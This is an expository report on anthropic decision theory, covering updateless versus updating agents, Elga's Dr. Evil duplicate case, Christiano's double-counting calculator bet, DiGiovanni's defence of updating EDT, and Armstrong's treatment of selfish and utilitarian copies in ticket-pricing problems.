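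The reply about inputs leaves a difficulty for self-interested agents. Two copies of an updateless agent share one utility function over the same outcomes, so they agree on the relative value of a dollar for the first copy and a dollar for the second, whereas two copies of an ordinary selfish person would each want the dollar for herself. One could hold the selfish copies to the values their original had before the copying, or give each her own utility function. The precommitment argument favours the first option only if the copies should still follow the original's values. Dai himself came to doubt that anyone could show updateless choice to be correct before settling whether this kind of selfishness is a mistake.

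## The view that only those in your present situation count

A selfish copy who wakes up in a green room can object that the updateless plan requires her to weigh the losses in the red rooms. She can see that she isn't in one, so those losses will fall on other people. The gains and losses that might be hers belong to the copies who see and remember exactly what she does, so on this view she should count only those copies. She can be only one of them, so she should average their payoffs instead of adding them up.

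Paul Christiano's *EDT with updating double counts* gives a small version of the button case (EDT is evidential decision theory). Copy A's button costs her $1 and gives copy B $2, while B's button does nothing. Before they learn their letters, each expects to gain 50 cents if both press. Once A sees the letter "A", she has nothing to gain from pressing, so she won't press if she is selfish in the ordinary sense.

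People normally treat their own interests this way. Someone who learns that her lottery ticket has lost stops making plans for the money, although the ticket was worth something when she bought it. Learning which copy one is could work the same way. Counting only one's present situation also removes the problem of how far back to go, since an agent who updates uses the evidence she has when she acts.

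### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

A thoroughly selfish person might want to go further and count only himself. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga argues that someone who knows he has a duplicate can't do this, because he doesn't know which of the two he is.

In Elga's story, Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, ready to destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never misleads anyone. The Force writes that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation, where Dup has the same experiences and is reading the same message. If Dup performs the actions of surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

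Dr. Evil doesn't care about duplicates, and before the message came, when he was sure of being Dr. Evil, he could have planned to ignore any threat against one. Elga argues that he can't stay sure once he has read the message. He remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but he knows that Dup seems to remember this too. Elga compares him to a man locked overnight in the trunk of a car, who knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, with no memory of the first waking. When the man wakes and remembers no earlier waking, he shouldn't conclude that it is one o'clock.

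Dr. Evil can use Elga's principle of indifference to decide how to divide his confidence. If two people in the same possible world are in states that feel exactly alike, someone in that state should give equal credence to being either of them. Without the restriction to one world, you would have to think you were as likely to be a deluded brain in a vat in some quite different world as to be the person you take yourself to be. The restriction also lets users of SIA and SSA both accept the principle, since they disagree about how to divide credence between worlds.

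In the argument for the principle, researchers duplicate a man named Al in his sleep, and the next morning both men wake in indistinguishable states. Elga adds a coin toss that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads and affects nothing. When Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 10 percent. If he then learned that he was Al, it should stay at 10 percent, since the toss had nothing to do with the copying.

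Suppose he learned instead that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga holds that his credence in heads should still be 10 percent, and this is the controversial step. To support it, Elga changes the story so that only one man wakes, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails, while the other lies in a coma. Whoever wakes has exactly this information. But someone would wake in that state however the coin landed, so waking is no evidence about the coin.

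"Heads and Al" has a 10 percent probability when the only alternative is "tails and Al", and the same probability when the only alternative is "tails and duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, at 45 percent each. "Heads and Al" is a ninth as likely as either, or 5 percent, which leaves 5 percent for "heads and duplicate". So Al should be 50 percent confident that he is Al.

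There seems to be good reason to reject the objection that Al should trust his memories and be confident that he is Al. In the coma version, whoever woke would then be confident that the coin had landed heads, despite odds of nine to one against it, and Al could predict this the night before.

Dr. Evil should therefore think there is a 50% chance that he is Dup. Elga concludes that he should surrender, because his plans aren't worth that risk of torture. Elga is not entirely comfortable with this conclusion, because Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and due to be tortured if it surrendered. He would then probably be one of those brains and should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains and Dr. Evil with millions, so the fate of the Earth would depend on who had built more.

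### What to believe and what to add up

Dr. Evil needs only a credence about which man he is. If he surrenders, Dup will too, but he can ignore this because neither man's fate depends on what the other does. In most copying problems, an agent must form a belief about her situation and then separately decide which consequences to credit to her choice.

Anthony DiGiovanni's 2024 post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* sets out the options for the first step. Let $m(w)$ be the number of observers in world $w$ who have exactly your evidence, and $M(w)$ the number of all observers there. Each rule multiplies the prior probability of $w$ by a factor and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. ("Class" in the table has the older sense of the observers one reasons as if drawn from.)

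| Rule | Factor for world $w$ |
|---|---|
| SIA | $m(w)$ |
| SSA, widest class | $m(w)/M(w)$ |
| SSA, narrowest class | 1 if $m(w)>0$, otherwise 0 |

The narrowest reference class contains only the observers who share your evidence. If you use it, you rule out worlds with no such observer and otherwise leave the probabilities unchanged, which is close to not updating at all.

DiGiovanni derives the other two rules by asking how likely you were to exist in $w$ and, given that you exist there, how likely you were to be one of the $m(w)$ observers with your evidence. If you could equally have been any of the $M(w)$ observers in $w$, the second probability is $m(w)/M(w)$. If you were also bound to exist, the two probabilities multiply to $m(w)/M(w)$, as in SSA with the widest reference class. If your chance of existing was instead proportional to $M(w)$, the $M(w)$ terms cancel and leave SIA.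 Someone who thinks he could only have been the person he is will reject the derivation, and a commenter on the post complained that DiGiovanni gives no argument against that position. Philosophers have not settled this step. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, still has to argue that Beauty's credence in heads should fall below 1/2 when somebody wakes her from a dream.

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about the second step. According to *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a causal decision theorist in Sleeping Beauty thinks her other self might make any choice, so she counts only her present act, while an evidential decision theorist expects her other self to choose as she does, so she counts both acts.

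### The calculator bet

Christiano's main example shows what can go wrong when an agent combines the two steps. You are offered a bet that wins you $1 if a mathematical statement X is true and loses you $1,000 if X is false. You initially consider X 50 percent likely to be true, but then a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1 percent of the time, at random, displays "true". You should now be 99 percent confident of X. At that confidence you should risk at most $99 to win $1, so the bet looks terrible.

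Suppose, however, that the universe is large enough to contain $N$ copies of you with the same decision to make, each with her own calculator, and that you care about the total that all of them win. If X is true, $0.99N$ copies see "true" and take the bet when you do. If X is false, only $0.01N$ do. An evidential decision theorist who has updated on her calculator's answer therefore expects a total of

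$$0.99\times 0.99N-0.01\times 0.01N\times 1000=0.9801N-0.1N\approx 0.88N$$

dollars from accepting, and she accepts. She would go on accepting until the possible loss reached $9,801, as though she were 99.99 percent confident of X.

Christiano's diagnosis is that she uses the calculator's answer twice. It raises her credence in X, and it comes in again when she works out how many copies would have seen the same answer and would bet with her. He thinks an evidential decision theorist who cares about all her copies can't avoid the second use, since adding up over the copies is what her theory tells her to do. So he gives up the first. She should start from the original 50 percent:

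$$0.5\times 0.99N-0.5\times 0.01N\times 1000\approx -4.5N$$

She now refuses, and the largest loss she would risk for a dollar is again $99. Christiano adds that the usual arguments for updating concern how to bet, or how many observers in each world would see what you see. He concludes that, for this kind of agent, updating describes part of the expected utility calculation rather than a step before it.

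Combining the two choices gives four kinds of agent. The table shows the largest loss each would risk to win a dollar when the winnings go into a common fund.

| | Credits her choice with her own bet | Credits it with all her copies' bets |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to 99 percent | $99 | $9,801 |
| Stays at 50 percent | $1 | $99 |

An agent gets the sensible figure if she uses the calculator's answer exactly once, no matter where. The agent in the lower left corner never uses it, which is why commenters on the post pointed out that causal decision theorists need to update even in mundane cases. The two agents who risk $99 illustrate Armstrong's observation that SIA with causal decision theory matches SSA with evidential decision theory. According to Oesterheld, the philosopher Rachael Briggs showed that both pairings recommend the best ex ante policy in a class of problems, provided SSA uses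 its narrowest reference class.

### Whether the second count is a mistake

One commenter on the calculator bet defended the agent who counts twice. The commenter argued that the copies who bet along with her are real and her choice is correlated with theirs, so leaving them out would ignore part of what she achieves.

The commenter supported this with a variation in which every copy bets on whatever her own calculator displays, winning $10 if it is right and losing $1,000 if it is wrong. Whether X is true or false, the copies together win $9.90N$ dollars and lose $10N$ dollars, so they should decline. In the original game, only copies who see "true" may bet. If X is true, all who bet win, and the copies with faulty calculators lose nothing because they cannot bet. The commenter considered this a real improvement.

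But the restriction also excludes the copies who would have won if X were false. At the commenter's stakes, the original game brings in $9.90N$ dollars if X is true and loses $10N$ if it is false. The two cases were equally likely before anyone looked at a calculator, so the average result is a loss of $0.05N$. That is half the loss in the variation, but on average half as many people bet, so the average loss per bet is the same.

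Suppose each copy keeps her own winnings and cares about nothing else. With Christiano's stakes, she expects $0.99 − $10 = −$9.01 from the bet, so she refuses. The other copies' bets can't affect what she wins or loses, so it makes no difference whether she thinks of herself as choosing for them. Updating is therefore correct for a selfish agent in this game, and nothing gets counted twice.

Suppose that all the winnings go to one charity, and that the copies play 200 rounds with different statements, half of them true. If they accept every bet, the charity gains $99N$ dollars from the 100 rounds with true statements and loses $1,000N$ dollars from the 100 with false ones, for a net loss of $901N$ dollars. Yet each copy who bets expects her round to bring in $0.88N$ dollars. This figure is correct as an average over bettors, because 99 percent of all bets are placed in rounds where the charity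 gains $0.99N$ dollars, and 1 percent in rounds where it loses $10N$ dollars. But that average counts each good round $0.99N$ times and each bad one $0.01N$ times, while the charity receives the result of each round only once.

The second count reflects the fact that the other copies also bet, but combining it with the updated credence gives an average over bettors, as in the green-room dilemma. A person who wants to help the charity should care about the average over rounds instead.

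### Why a certain loss might not be irrational

DiGiovanni grants that an evidential decision theorist who updates will accept bets like these, but denies that this shows anything wrong with her. He tests his position on a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets offered at different times that each look good when offered but together guarantee a loss. His example, adapted from Briggs, uses Sleeping Beauty, and the version below adds specific sums.

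On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $15.20 if the coin lands heads and loses $14.90 if it lands tails. It is worth 15 cents to her, so she takes it. At each waking she can take another bet, which loses $19.90 on heads and wins $5.10 on tails. If she uses SIA, her credence in tails is now 2/3. As an evidential decision theorist, she also expects to take the same bet at both wakings after tails, which would win her $10.20. She values accepting at

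$$\tfrac13\times(-19.90)+\tfrac23\times 10.20\approx 0.17$$

dollars and accepts. After heads she has won $15.20 and lost $19.90. After tails she has lost $14.90 and won $10.20. Either way she is $4.70 poorer.

She is trapped only if she both uses SIA and counts the bets at both wakings. If she used SIA but counted only the bet in front of her, she would value it at −$3.23 and refuse. If she counted both wakings but kept her credence at 1/2, she would value it at −$4.85 and also refuse.

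DiGiovanni considers two cases. In the first, Beauty can commit on Sunday to a plan for the whole experiment. She has nothing to update on yet and can see that the two bets together lose money, so she commits to taking only the first. She therefore can't be exploited when she is able to commit. In the second case, she can't commit. She wakes up with the Sunday bet already made, believes that tails is twice as likely as heads, and has one decision left. Given that belief, accepting the second bet is better than refusing it. DiGiovanni sees no reason why she should evaluate this decision from Sunday's point of view, which she no longer occupies. If the coin landed tails, the world in which it landed heads doesn't exist, however likely it was on Sunday.

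He later noted that his position has a precedent in Hedden's 2015 defence of "time-slice rationality". According to Hedden, everyone accepts that several people can each act reasonably and still produce a result that is bad for all of them. A Dutch book argument spread over time relies on the assumption that this can't happen to one person at different times, which defenders of time-slice rationality deny.

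This reply is consistent, but the Beauty who wakes up shares a bank account with the Beauty who made Sunday's bet. She knows when she accepts the second bet that the account will end up $4.70 lower whatever happened. If she wants as much money in that account as possible, it is hard to see what she gains by accepting. DiGiovanni would answer that she gains in expectation, given her credence and the influence she takes herself to have, and that the objection assumes the ex ante standard he rejects.

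### Acting as if one had promised

If Beauty would have committed herself on Sunday, perhaps she should act as though she had. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* calls this "generalized precommitment", a single resolution to always do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. Its summary presents this as something like cooperating with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory itself. On that reading, Beauty can agree with DiGiovanni about her expected utility and still refuse the second bet, much as someone might keep a promise that has become inconvenient.

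A commenter put a stronger version to DiGiovanni. Suppose you decide today to stop updating and to use your current beliefs as your fixed starting point. You might then reflect that you would have made the same decision at fifteen if you had known about the idea, and that you can correct this historical accident by acting as if you had. DiGiovanni answered that there is no mistake to correct. A hypothetical predecessor who had to choose between plans before knowing who he was would have wanted something different, but that isn't DiGiovanni's perspective, and nobody bound him to it. He accepts that you should commit yourself now if this will help in future, but denies that this gives you a reason to honour commitments nobody made.

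The disagreement is about whether one cares about the person who would have made the commitment. Dr. Evil is an awkward case for those who think one should keep promises one only would have made. He would have promised in advance never to surrender to spare a duplicate, but if he is the duplicate, keeping that promise means being tortured for someone else's benefit.

### Whether beliefs should depend on values

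DiGiovanni also argues that Christiano's remedy wrongly makes people's beliefs depend on their decision theory. Under the remedy, evidential decision theorists should not update, but causal decision theorists must. Someone unsure which theory is correct would have to adjust her beliefs about the world to fit her uncertainty about how to make decisions. DiGiovanni can think of no other subject where this would be reasonable.

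The remedy also depends on caring about one's copies. In one of his examples, ten people enter a room, and God picks one of them at random and then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, only the chosen person gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. God offers everyone in a red jacket a bet that wins, say, $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. You find that you have a red jacket, and you can't see the others.

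If you don't update, your credence in heads stays at 1/2, because someone would have a red jacket either way. If you are also selfish, the bet seems worth $2 to you, so you accept. But beforehand, each of the ten people had a 5 percent chance of winning $5 and a 50 percent chance of losing $1, an average loss of 25 cents. Updating lowers your credence in heads to 1/11, which makes the bet worth about −45 cents, so you refuse. If you had cared equally about everyone in a red jacket and expected them all to accept, you could have refused without updating, because tails would have cost the group $10. Ex ante optimality therefore favours updating if you are selfish and not updating if you are altruistic. DiGiovanni adds, citing a two-room example by Vincent Conitzer, that even an altruist who doesn't update can be vulnerable to a diachronic Dutch book if she expects people with slightly different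 evidence to choose as she does.

A commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the clash between updating and evidential decision theory, arguing that two recipes for purple paint may both work, one adding the red before the blue and the other after, but that this is no reason to combine them and add red twice. DiGiovanni replied that SIA and evidential decision theory are not two recipes for the same thing, since SIA concerns what to believe and evidential decision theory concerns what to do, and that he had never been trying to produce the best ex ante policy.

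### The dispute since 2025

DiGiovanni defended his method in general terms in *How to not do decision theory backwards* (March 2026). He argues that a reason for an act is a consideration that makes it worth choosing, and that a strong feeling that the act is right is not itself such a reason. On his view, one should judge reasons on their own merits, without working back from the verdicts one would like. By this standard, it isn't enough that Christiano finds it clear that one should bet at 99 percent. But the loss to the charity is a reason, and anyone who wants to help the charity has to weigh it.

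In *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*, Finnveden agrees with Christiano. He thinks the double counting arises in such mundane situations that it looks like an avoidable accounting error rather than a deep conflict of values. Someone replied that the calculator verdict is not obviously problematic. Finnveden had also objected that an agent who updates might buy a bad lottery ticket and resolve to copy itself if it won. The same person attributed this problem to evidential decision theory, which recommends acts because they would be good news.

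Finnveden sees a difficulty for his own side, though, because mathematical proofs raise a similar problem. A comment under Christiano's post, revised in 2026, describes copies who each have time to work on only one of two unproved statements. The statements are independent, and each is 50 percent likely to be true. Half the copies try to prove one and half the other, and they succeed if it is true. Suppose you prove yours and are offered a bet that both are true. Your credence that both are true is now 1/2, but twice as many copies will hold a proof if both are true as if only one is. If you expect every copy with a proof to bet as you do, you will be willing to risk $2 to win $1, although the group breaks even only at even odds.

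An agent could avoid double counting by never revising her starting probabilities, even after a proof, but Finnveden doubts that any real agent can do this, since nobody begins with a complete and consistent set of probabilities. People work out what they think when a question comes up, which is itself a kind of learning. One response is that any beliefs an agent needs in order to reason this way must be shared by everyone whose choices are correlated with hers, so those beliefs could not cause double counting. Finnveden finds this plausible but not very robust, because agents might start from somewhat different assumptions and still choose alike.

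## The view that the agents' values set the weights, and the selfish case

The dispute over double counting is about whether a copy should revise her beliefs before she works out the consequences of her choice. Armstrong avoids that question with his anthropic decision theory, which he put forward in 2011 and revised in 2017. ("Anthropic" reasoning is reasoning from the fact of one's own existence.) The theory never uses a probability of being one copy rather than another. Its recommendations depend instead on how the copies value one another, so a copy who cares about the others' winnings may bet differently from one who doesn't, even with the same evidence.

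### Linked decisions

The theory uses only what halfers and thirders already agree on: the ordinary probability of each world, the agent's utility function, the fact that the copies are identical, and standard decision theory for problems without copies. Since identical copies make the same decision, some combinations of choices can't occur. Armstrong calls such a restriction a linking.

Agents who are not identical can also be linked if they believe that they are linked. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If both players are sure that they will choose alike, each expects the other to match her choice, so both cooperate and the belief comes true. If both are sure that they will choose differently, each betrays, expecting the other to cooperate, and the belief is false. Armstrong calls a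 linking self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it.

An agent who follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same. She then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the original probabilities of the worlds. Armstrong presents this as updateless choice applied to copying problems. Agents who differ may prefer different linkings, and Armstrong leaves open how they should divide the gains. Exact copies don't have this problem, because neither can expect to gain at the other's expense by following the same plan.

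Copies may still want different things. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists who both believe in "my country, right or wrong" but live in different countries, so their identically worded preferences conflict. Two selfish copies who each think "everything to me" conflict in the same way, so the utility function has to specify how a copy regards the others.

### Three principles

Armstrong derives the decisions of exact copies from three principles, starting with the one he finds most intuitive.

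His principle of anthropic diachronic consistency is that an agent can commit herself to a later decision unless her later self won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. She might put money in escrow, make a public promise, or resolve to be consistent. Beauty can bind both of her later selves on Sunday, but on Monday she can't bind her Tuesday self, who will have forgotten the commitment. The principle also doesn't cover selfish copies, because each wants the winnings for herself.

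Under the next principle, the irrelevance of outside details, identical agents should decide alike in any two problems that give them the same choices, consequences and probabilities, however the problems arose. Armstrong needs this for the incubator, where nobody exists beforehand to make a commitment. He imagines giving Beauty another drug that erases her memories from before Monday, then offering to sell them back for long enough to make her decision. It seems that she shouldn't pay, since they wouldn't affect what she ought to do. People who come out of an incubator can therefore decide as though an earlier self had planned for them.

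For selfish agents, Armstrong needs the last principle, the irrelevance of inside details. Under this principle, agents should choose alike in two problems if they know that both have the same set-up, the same possible linked decisions, and the same utility for each agent under each of those decisions. A causal decision theorist may object that talk of linked decisions assumes evidential decision theory. Armstrong replies that any agent would want others, including her own future copies, to follow the principle, so selfish agents could treat it as a deal that benefits them all. This makes the principle a useful bargain, but it is less clear that reason requires it.

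### The price of a ticket

A coin toss produces one copy if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. Someone offers Beauty a ticket each time she wakes, or offers one to each person the incubator creates. Each ticket pays one dollar if the coin landed tails. What is the highest price $x$ she should pay for a ticket?

If she is devoted to a cause, such as making paperclips, and will spend all her winnings on it, it makes no difference to her which copy wins. On Sunday she reasons that her later selves will lose $x$ once after heads and gain $1-x$ twice after tails. A policy of buying is worth

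$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)=1-\tfrac32x$$

dollars to the cause, so she commits them to buying at any price below 2/3 of a dollar.

A total utilitarian cares about people's welfare rather than a cause, but she also adds up the gains, so she solves the same equation, $-x+2(1-x)=0$, and pays up to 2/3. This doesn't require her to be generous towards everyone. She may prefer having a chocolate bar to letting Cinderella have it, as long as she doesn't mind which of her own copies gets it.

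An average utilitarian divides the total gain by the number of people. The average is $-x$ after heads and $1-x$ after tails, since each of the two copies then gains $1-x$. The expected value of buying is $\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12(1-x)=\tfrac12-x$, so she pays up to 50 cents.

In this report's terms, the total gives a price of 2/3 and the world average gives 1/2. We would expect these prices from a thirder and a halfer respectively, but both utilitarians used a probability of 1/2 for the coin throughout.

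*Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (Armstrong 2011) gives an example in which it makes sense for one person to average over her own wakings. Beauty takes her winnings in chocolate, eats it at once, and wakes a week later. Because of the drug, she remembers only one of the two wakings after tails. If she values only the memory of the chocolate, having it at both wakings is no better than having it at one.

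### Strangers in the average

So far the average utilitarian has averaged over the copies alone. Suppose that she also cares about $k$ other people, whom the bet doesn't affect. After tails, buying raises the average by $2(1-x)/(2+k)$, and after heads it lowers it by $x/(1+k)$. These balance at

$$x=\frac{2(1+k)}{4+3k}.$$

With no strangers, the price is 50 cents. It rises to 57 cents with one stranger and 65 cents with ten. With thousands, it is just below 67 cents, the total utilitarian's price.

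SSA has a similar difficulty, since enlarging the class of observers from which one reasons as if randomly drawn can bring its answers close to SIA's. Armstrong regards the two difficulties as closely analogous. Changing the people whose welfare an agent averages changes its decisions, much as changing the class changes its probabilities. The welfare approach has the advantage of replacing an arbitrary-looking class with a question about whom the agent cares about. It is still odd that the price of a ticket should depend on the number of strangers when none of them can gain or lose by it.

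Average utilitarians can also act as though they accepted the Doomsday argument. That argument, which relies on SSA, says humanity will probably die out soon, because otherwise we would be surprisingly early members of a very long history. In Armstrong's example, an average utilitarian chooses between two tickets. One pays a dollar if humanity survives, and the other pays a dollar if an unrelated, equally likely event occurs. A dollar raises the average less in a larger population. If each event has an even chance, and survival would mean ten times as many people in all, the unrelated ticket is worth 5.5 times as much to her. She therefore chooses it, even though she gives survival a probability of 1/2.

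Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher is a puzzle for SIA. Physicists don't yet know whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and some are about to run an experiment to find out. The philosopher tells them that the larger universe is already almost certain, because it contains so many more observers. Armstrong supposes that the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one a trillion trillion of them. If each wants the greatest total winnings for all, it makes sense to bet on the large universe at a trillion trillion to one, because a win there happens a trillion trillion times over. The enormous odds then reflect how much money is at stake in the large universe, and they no longer look like arrogance about physics. If the philosopher is selfish, Armstrong says, he should bet at even odds, but this verdict depends on what selfishness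 is.

### Selfish copies and isomorphic decisions

A selfish copy cares only about her own winnings, so she has no shared goal to guide her choice. In his 2011 post, Armstrong pointed out that her payoffs nevertheless match those of the average utilitarian. If she buys, she gets $-x$ after heads and $1-x$ after tails. An average utilitarian gets the same payoffs in the same worlds, with the same probabilities and the same number of people. Whether the copies are selfish or average utilitarians, either all of them buy or none do.

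He therefore adopted an axiom of isomorphic decisions, an earlier form of the principle about inside details. Under it, an agent must make the same choice in any two situations with the same set-up, possible linked decisions and utilities under each decision. An average utilitarian pays up to 50 cents, so by this axiom a selfish copy should too.

But matching payoffs are not enough for the argument. A selfish copy who uses SIA also gets $-x$ after heads and $1-x$ after tails, but she gives tails a credence of 2/3. She therefore values the ticket at $(2-3x)/3$, which is the pooled average, and pays up to 67 cents. The axiom gives 50 cents only because it requires her to weight each world by its ordinary probability, and a thirder denies that she should.

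### The objections under the post

A commenter named Manfred tested the axiom on a version of the charity game in which each decider keeps the money. Heads makes one of ten people a decider, who gets $100 for "yea" and $700 for "nay". Tails makes nine of them deciders, who each get $1,000 for "yea" and $700 for "nay". For a selfish person, there is a 5 percent chance that the coin lands heads and she is the decider, and a 45 percent chance that it lands tails and she is one of the deciders. A policy of yea is therefore worth $455 to her, and a policy of nay is worth $350. When the money goes to charity instead, nay is better, with an expected $700 against $550 for yea. The two problems did not look isomorphic to Manfred.

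Armstrong answered that Manfred had compared selfish people with people who care about a charity, not with average utilitarians. An average utilitarian spreads the deciders' winnings over all ten players. That gives (100 + 9 × 1,000)/20 = $455 for yea and (700 + 9 × 700)/20 = $350 for nay, the same figures as for a selfish person. Manfred accepted the correction.

The figures match only because the average covers all ten players, including the non-deciders. Averaging over the deciders alone makes yea worth $550 and nay $700, which reverses the verdict. A selfish person who has just learned that she is a decider may well think that the deciders are the people she could be, so she needs to know which average the axiom refers to.

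Manfred's next example spread three copies over three worlds. Two coins are tossed. If both land heads, there is one person. If the first lands heads and the second tails, there is nobody. If the first lands tails, there is one person however the second lands. The ticket pays if the first coin landed tails. Everyone who exists loses $x$ after heads and gains $1-x$ after tails, just as in the incubator. But an average utilitarian now values buying at $\tfrac14(-x)+\tfrac12(1-x)$, taking the empty world as zero, and pays up to 67 cents. Manfred argued that if the axiom depends only on the outcomes each person can have, it connects this case to the original one, where she pays up to 50 cents.

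Armstrong objected that an average utilitarian averages within each world, so moving people between worlds changes what she cares about. Manfred agreed that this mattered and said it was missing from the axiom. Armstrong then required the same "set-up", meaning the same possible worlds with the same number of people in each. This excludes the example with three worlds.

Manfred's other point was that two agents can agree on the worlds, the probabilities and the payoffs and still combine them differently, if one of them gives a world with two people twice the weight. Armstrong replied, correctly, that such an agent can't be a total utilitarian, whose utility after tails is $2(1-x)$ rather than $1-x$. But a selfish thirder is such an agent, and the amended axiom doesn't explain what is wrong with her method.

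### Two questions from Wei Dai

Wei Dai asked what happens when a selfish copy learns where she is. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two rooms hold a copy. If it lands heads, there is a copy only in Room 1, and if it lands tails, there is one in each room. A copy learns that she is in Room 1, and someone offers her a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. How much should she pay for it?

Armstrong found that she will pay different prices before and after she learns which room she is in. Beforehand, she can plan to buy if she turns out to be in Room 1. After heads, this gains her $1-x$. After tails, she has only an even chance of being in Room 1, so the plan costs her $x/2$ on average. The plan is worth making at any price below 67 cents. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, buying costs her the full $x$ after tails, so she will pay only up to 50 cents. According to Armstrong, learning her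 room changes her utility as well as her information, because she no longer cares what happens in Room 2.

He conceded that this could leave her open to exploitation. Before she learns her room, a dealer could get her to agree to buy the ticket for 65 cents if she is in Room 1. When she learns that she is, she values the ticket at 50 cents and will sell it back for 55. The copy in Room 1 then loses ten cents, whichever way the coin landed. To avoid this she has to stick to her original plan, but a copy in Room 1 has no selfish reason to do so.

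Dai also asked about a case without copies. Suppose we bring in 100 people off the street and toss a coin. We tell 99 of them how it landed and tell the remaining one the opposite. If you hear "heads", most people would say you should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, but Dai argued that Armstrong's method gives 50 cents.

Armstrong didn't see why. If everyone who hears "heads" buys, then after heads 99 people gain $1-x$, and after tails one person loses $x$. Averaged over the 100 subjects, buying is worth

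$$\frac12\cdot\frac{99(1-x)-x}{100},$$

which is positive below 99 cents. Dai replied that this was the wrong average. To get 50 cents for the copy in Room 1, Armstrong had averaged over only the people she might be, given what she knew. The corresponding group here is the people who heard "heads". Their average result is $1-x$ after heads and $-x$ after tails, so they should pay only 50 cents. If Armstrong averaged over everybody here, he should do the same in the incubator, where the copy in Room 1 would then pay 67 cents.

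The fall from 99 cents to 50 therefore comes from averaging over only the subjects who heard "heads" instead of all 100. Dai concluded that an agent who always uses the narrower group never changes her betting odds in response to evidence, unless the evidence rules out some world altogether. In an infinite universe, where someone somewhere has every possible experience, no evidence would do that. Dai also called the method reflectively inconsistent, meaning that an agent who used it would, on reflection, wish she used another. Before the coin toss, every subject would want to be someone who pays up to 99 cents for the result she hears.

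In his last public reply, which he called preliminary, Armstrong said that one should also take into account that people are much more likely to hear "heads" if the coin landed heads. That restores the sensible price, because a given subject has a 99 percent chance of hearing "heads" if the coin landed heads and a 1 percent chance if it landed tails, and $0.99(1-x)-0.01x$ is positive below 99 cents. But a selfish agent who reasons like this weights the worlds by how likely *she* was to end up with her evidence. This is easy to work out for people off the street, since the same 100 exist either way, but in the incubator she would need to know how likely she was to exist.

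### Two kinds of selfishness

In the 2017 version, Armstrong no longer gives selfish copies a single price. Even a selfish person cares about her own future, or she would have no reason to plan. Ordinarily, the person who has her body tomorrow will also have her memories and character, so she never has to say which of these makes her care about that person, but copying can separate them.

To show the difference, Armstrong names the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Heads creates one of them, with an even chance of either, and tails creates both. If Beauty is physically selfish, she values only that particular individual, and she is indifferent to a world that contains Snow White alone. If she is psychologically selfish, she values whoever exists after heads, since that person is just like her in mind. After tails both kinds of selfish Beauty care only about Beauty. These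 are the results of buying the ticket:

| World | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Beauty alone (1/4) | $-x$ | $-x$ | $-x$ | $-x$ |
| Heads, Snow White alone (1/4) | $-x$ | $-x$ | 0 | $-x$ |
| Tails, both exist (1/2) | $2-2x$ | $1-x$ | $1-x$ | $1-x$ |
| Highest price | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The psychologically selfish Beauty has the same column as the average utilitarian, so the 2011 argument still holds for her. The physically selfish Beauty values buying at $\tfrac12-\tfrac34x$, half the total utilitarian's figure, so she pays the thirder's price without caring about anyone else.

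Halving every utility makes no difference to an agent with only one motive, but it can matter to one with mixed motives. Someone who weights the total utilitarian's figures and the psychologically selfish ones equally pays up to 60 cents. If she replaces the total utilitarian's figures with the physically selfish ones, she pays up to 57 cents.

The case for the higher price came partly from a forum discussion. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* presents the incubator as a ticket purchase of this kind, and an argument that grew out of it puts a gnome in each of the two cells. Each gnome cares only about the person in his own cell, and about nothing if the cell is empty. Heads fills one cell at random, and tails fills both. There are two gnomes however the coin lands, so they face an ordinary bet. A gnome expects $\tfrac14(-x)+\tfrac12(1-x)$ from a purchase in his cell, so he advises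 paying up to 67 cents. Any occupant wants exactly what her gnome wants, so it seems she should take his advice.

One reply is that the gnomes change the problem by fixing the population. Even average utilitarians would pay 67 cents if there were always two people and one of them had nothing to win or lose after heads. A defender can answer that this makes the gnomes useful, because they let us assess the bet without any uncertainty about who exists. But the occupant shares her gnome's interests only if she, too, is indifferent to the world in which her cell is empty and her exact double sits in the other. This is true of the physically selfish agent but not of the psychologically selfish one.

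Both kinds of selfishness have problems. The physically selfish calculation assumes that heads was equally likely to create either woman. If heads always creates Beauty, then she exists whichever way the coin lands and should pay up to 50 cents, while Snow White exists only after tails and should pay up to a dollar. Because they can't tell which of them they are, they have to compromise between the two prices. Giving the two women equal weight brings the price back to 67 cents, but this means imagining that one might be either woman before knowing whether one exists at all. Armstrong doubts that a "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be, can extend that far.

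Learning her name can change how much a psychologically selfish agent will pay. Suppose each copy learns her name before she buys. If Beauty then counts only purchases by someone called Beauty, she ignores the world with Snow White alone and will pay up to 67 cents. Snow White reasons in the same way. So each copy will pay at most 50 cents before she hears her name, even though she knows that either name would raise her limit to 67. Beauty can avoid this by treating her choice and Snow White's as linked. She then still counts Snow White's loss after heads and stays at 50 cents, but her price depends on what Snow White would do. In the 2011 argument, selfish copies could ignore this link.

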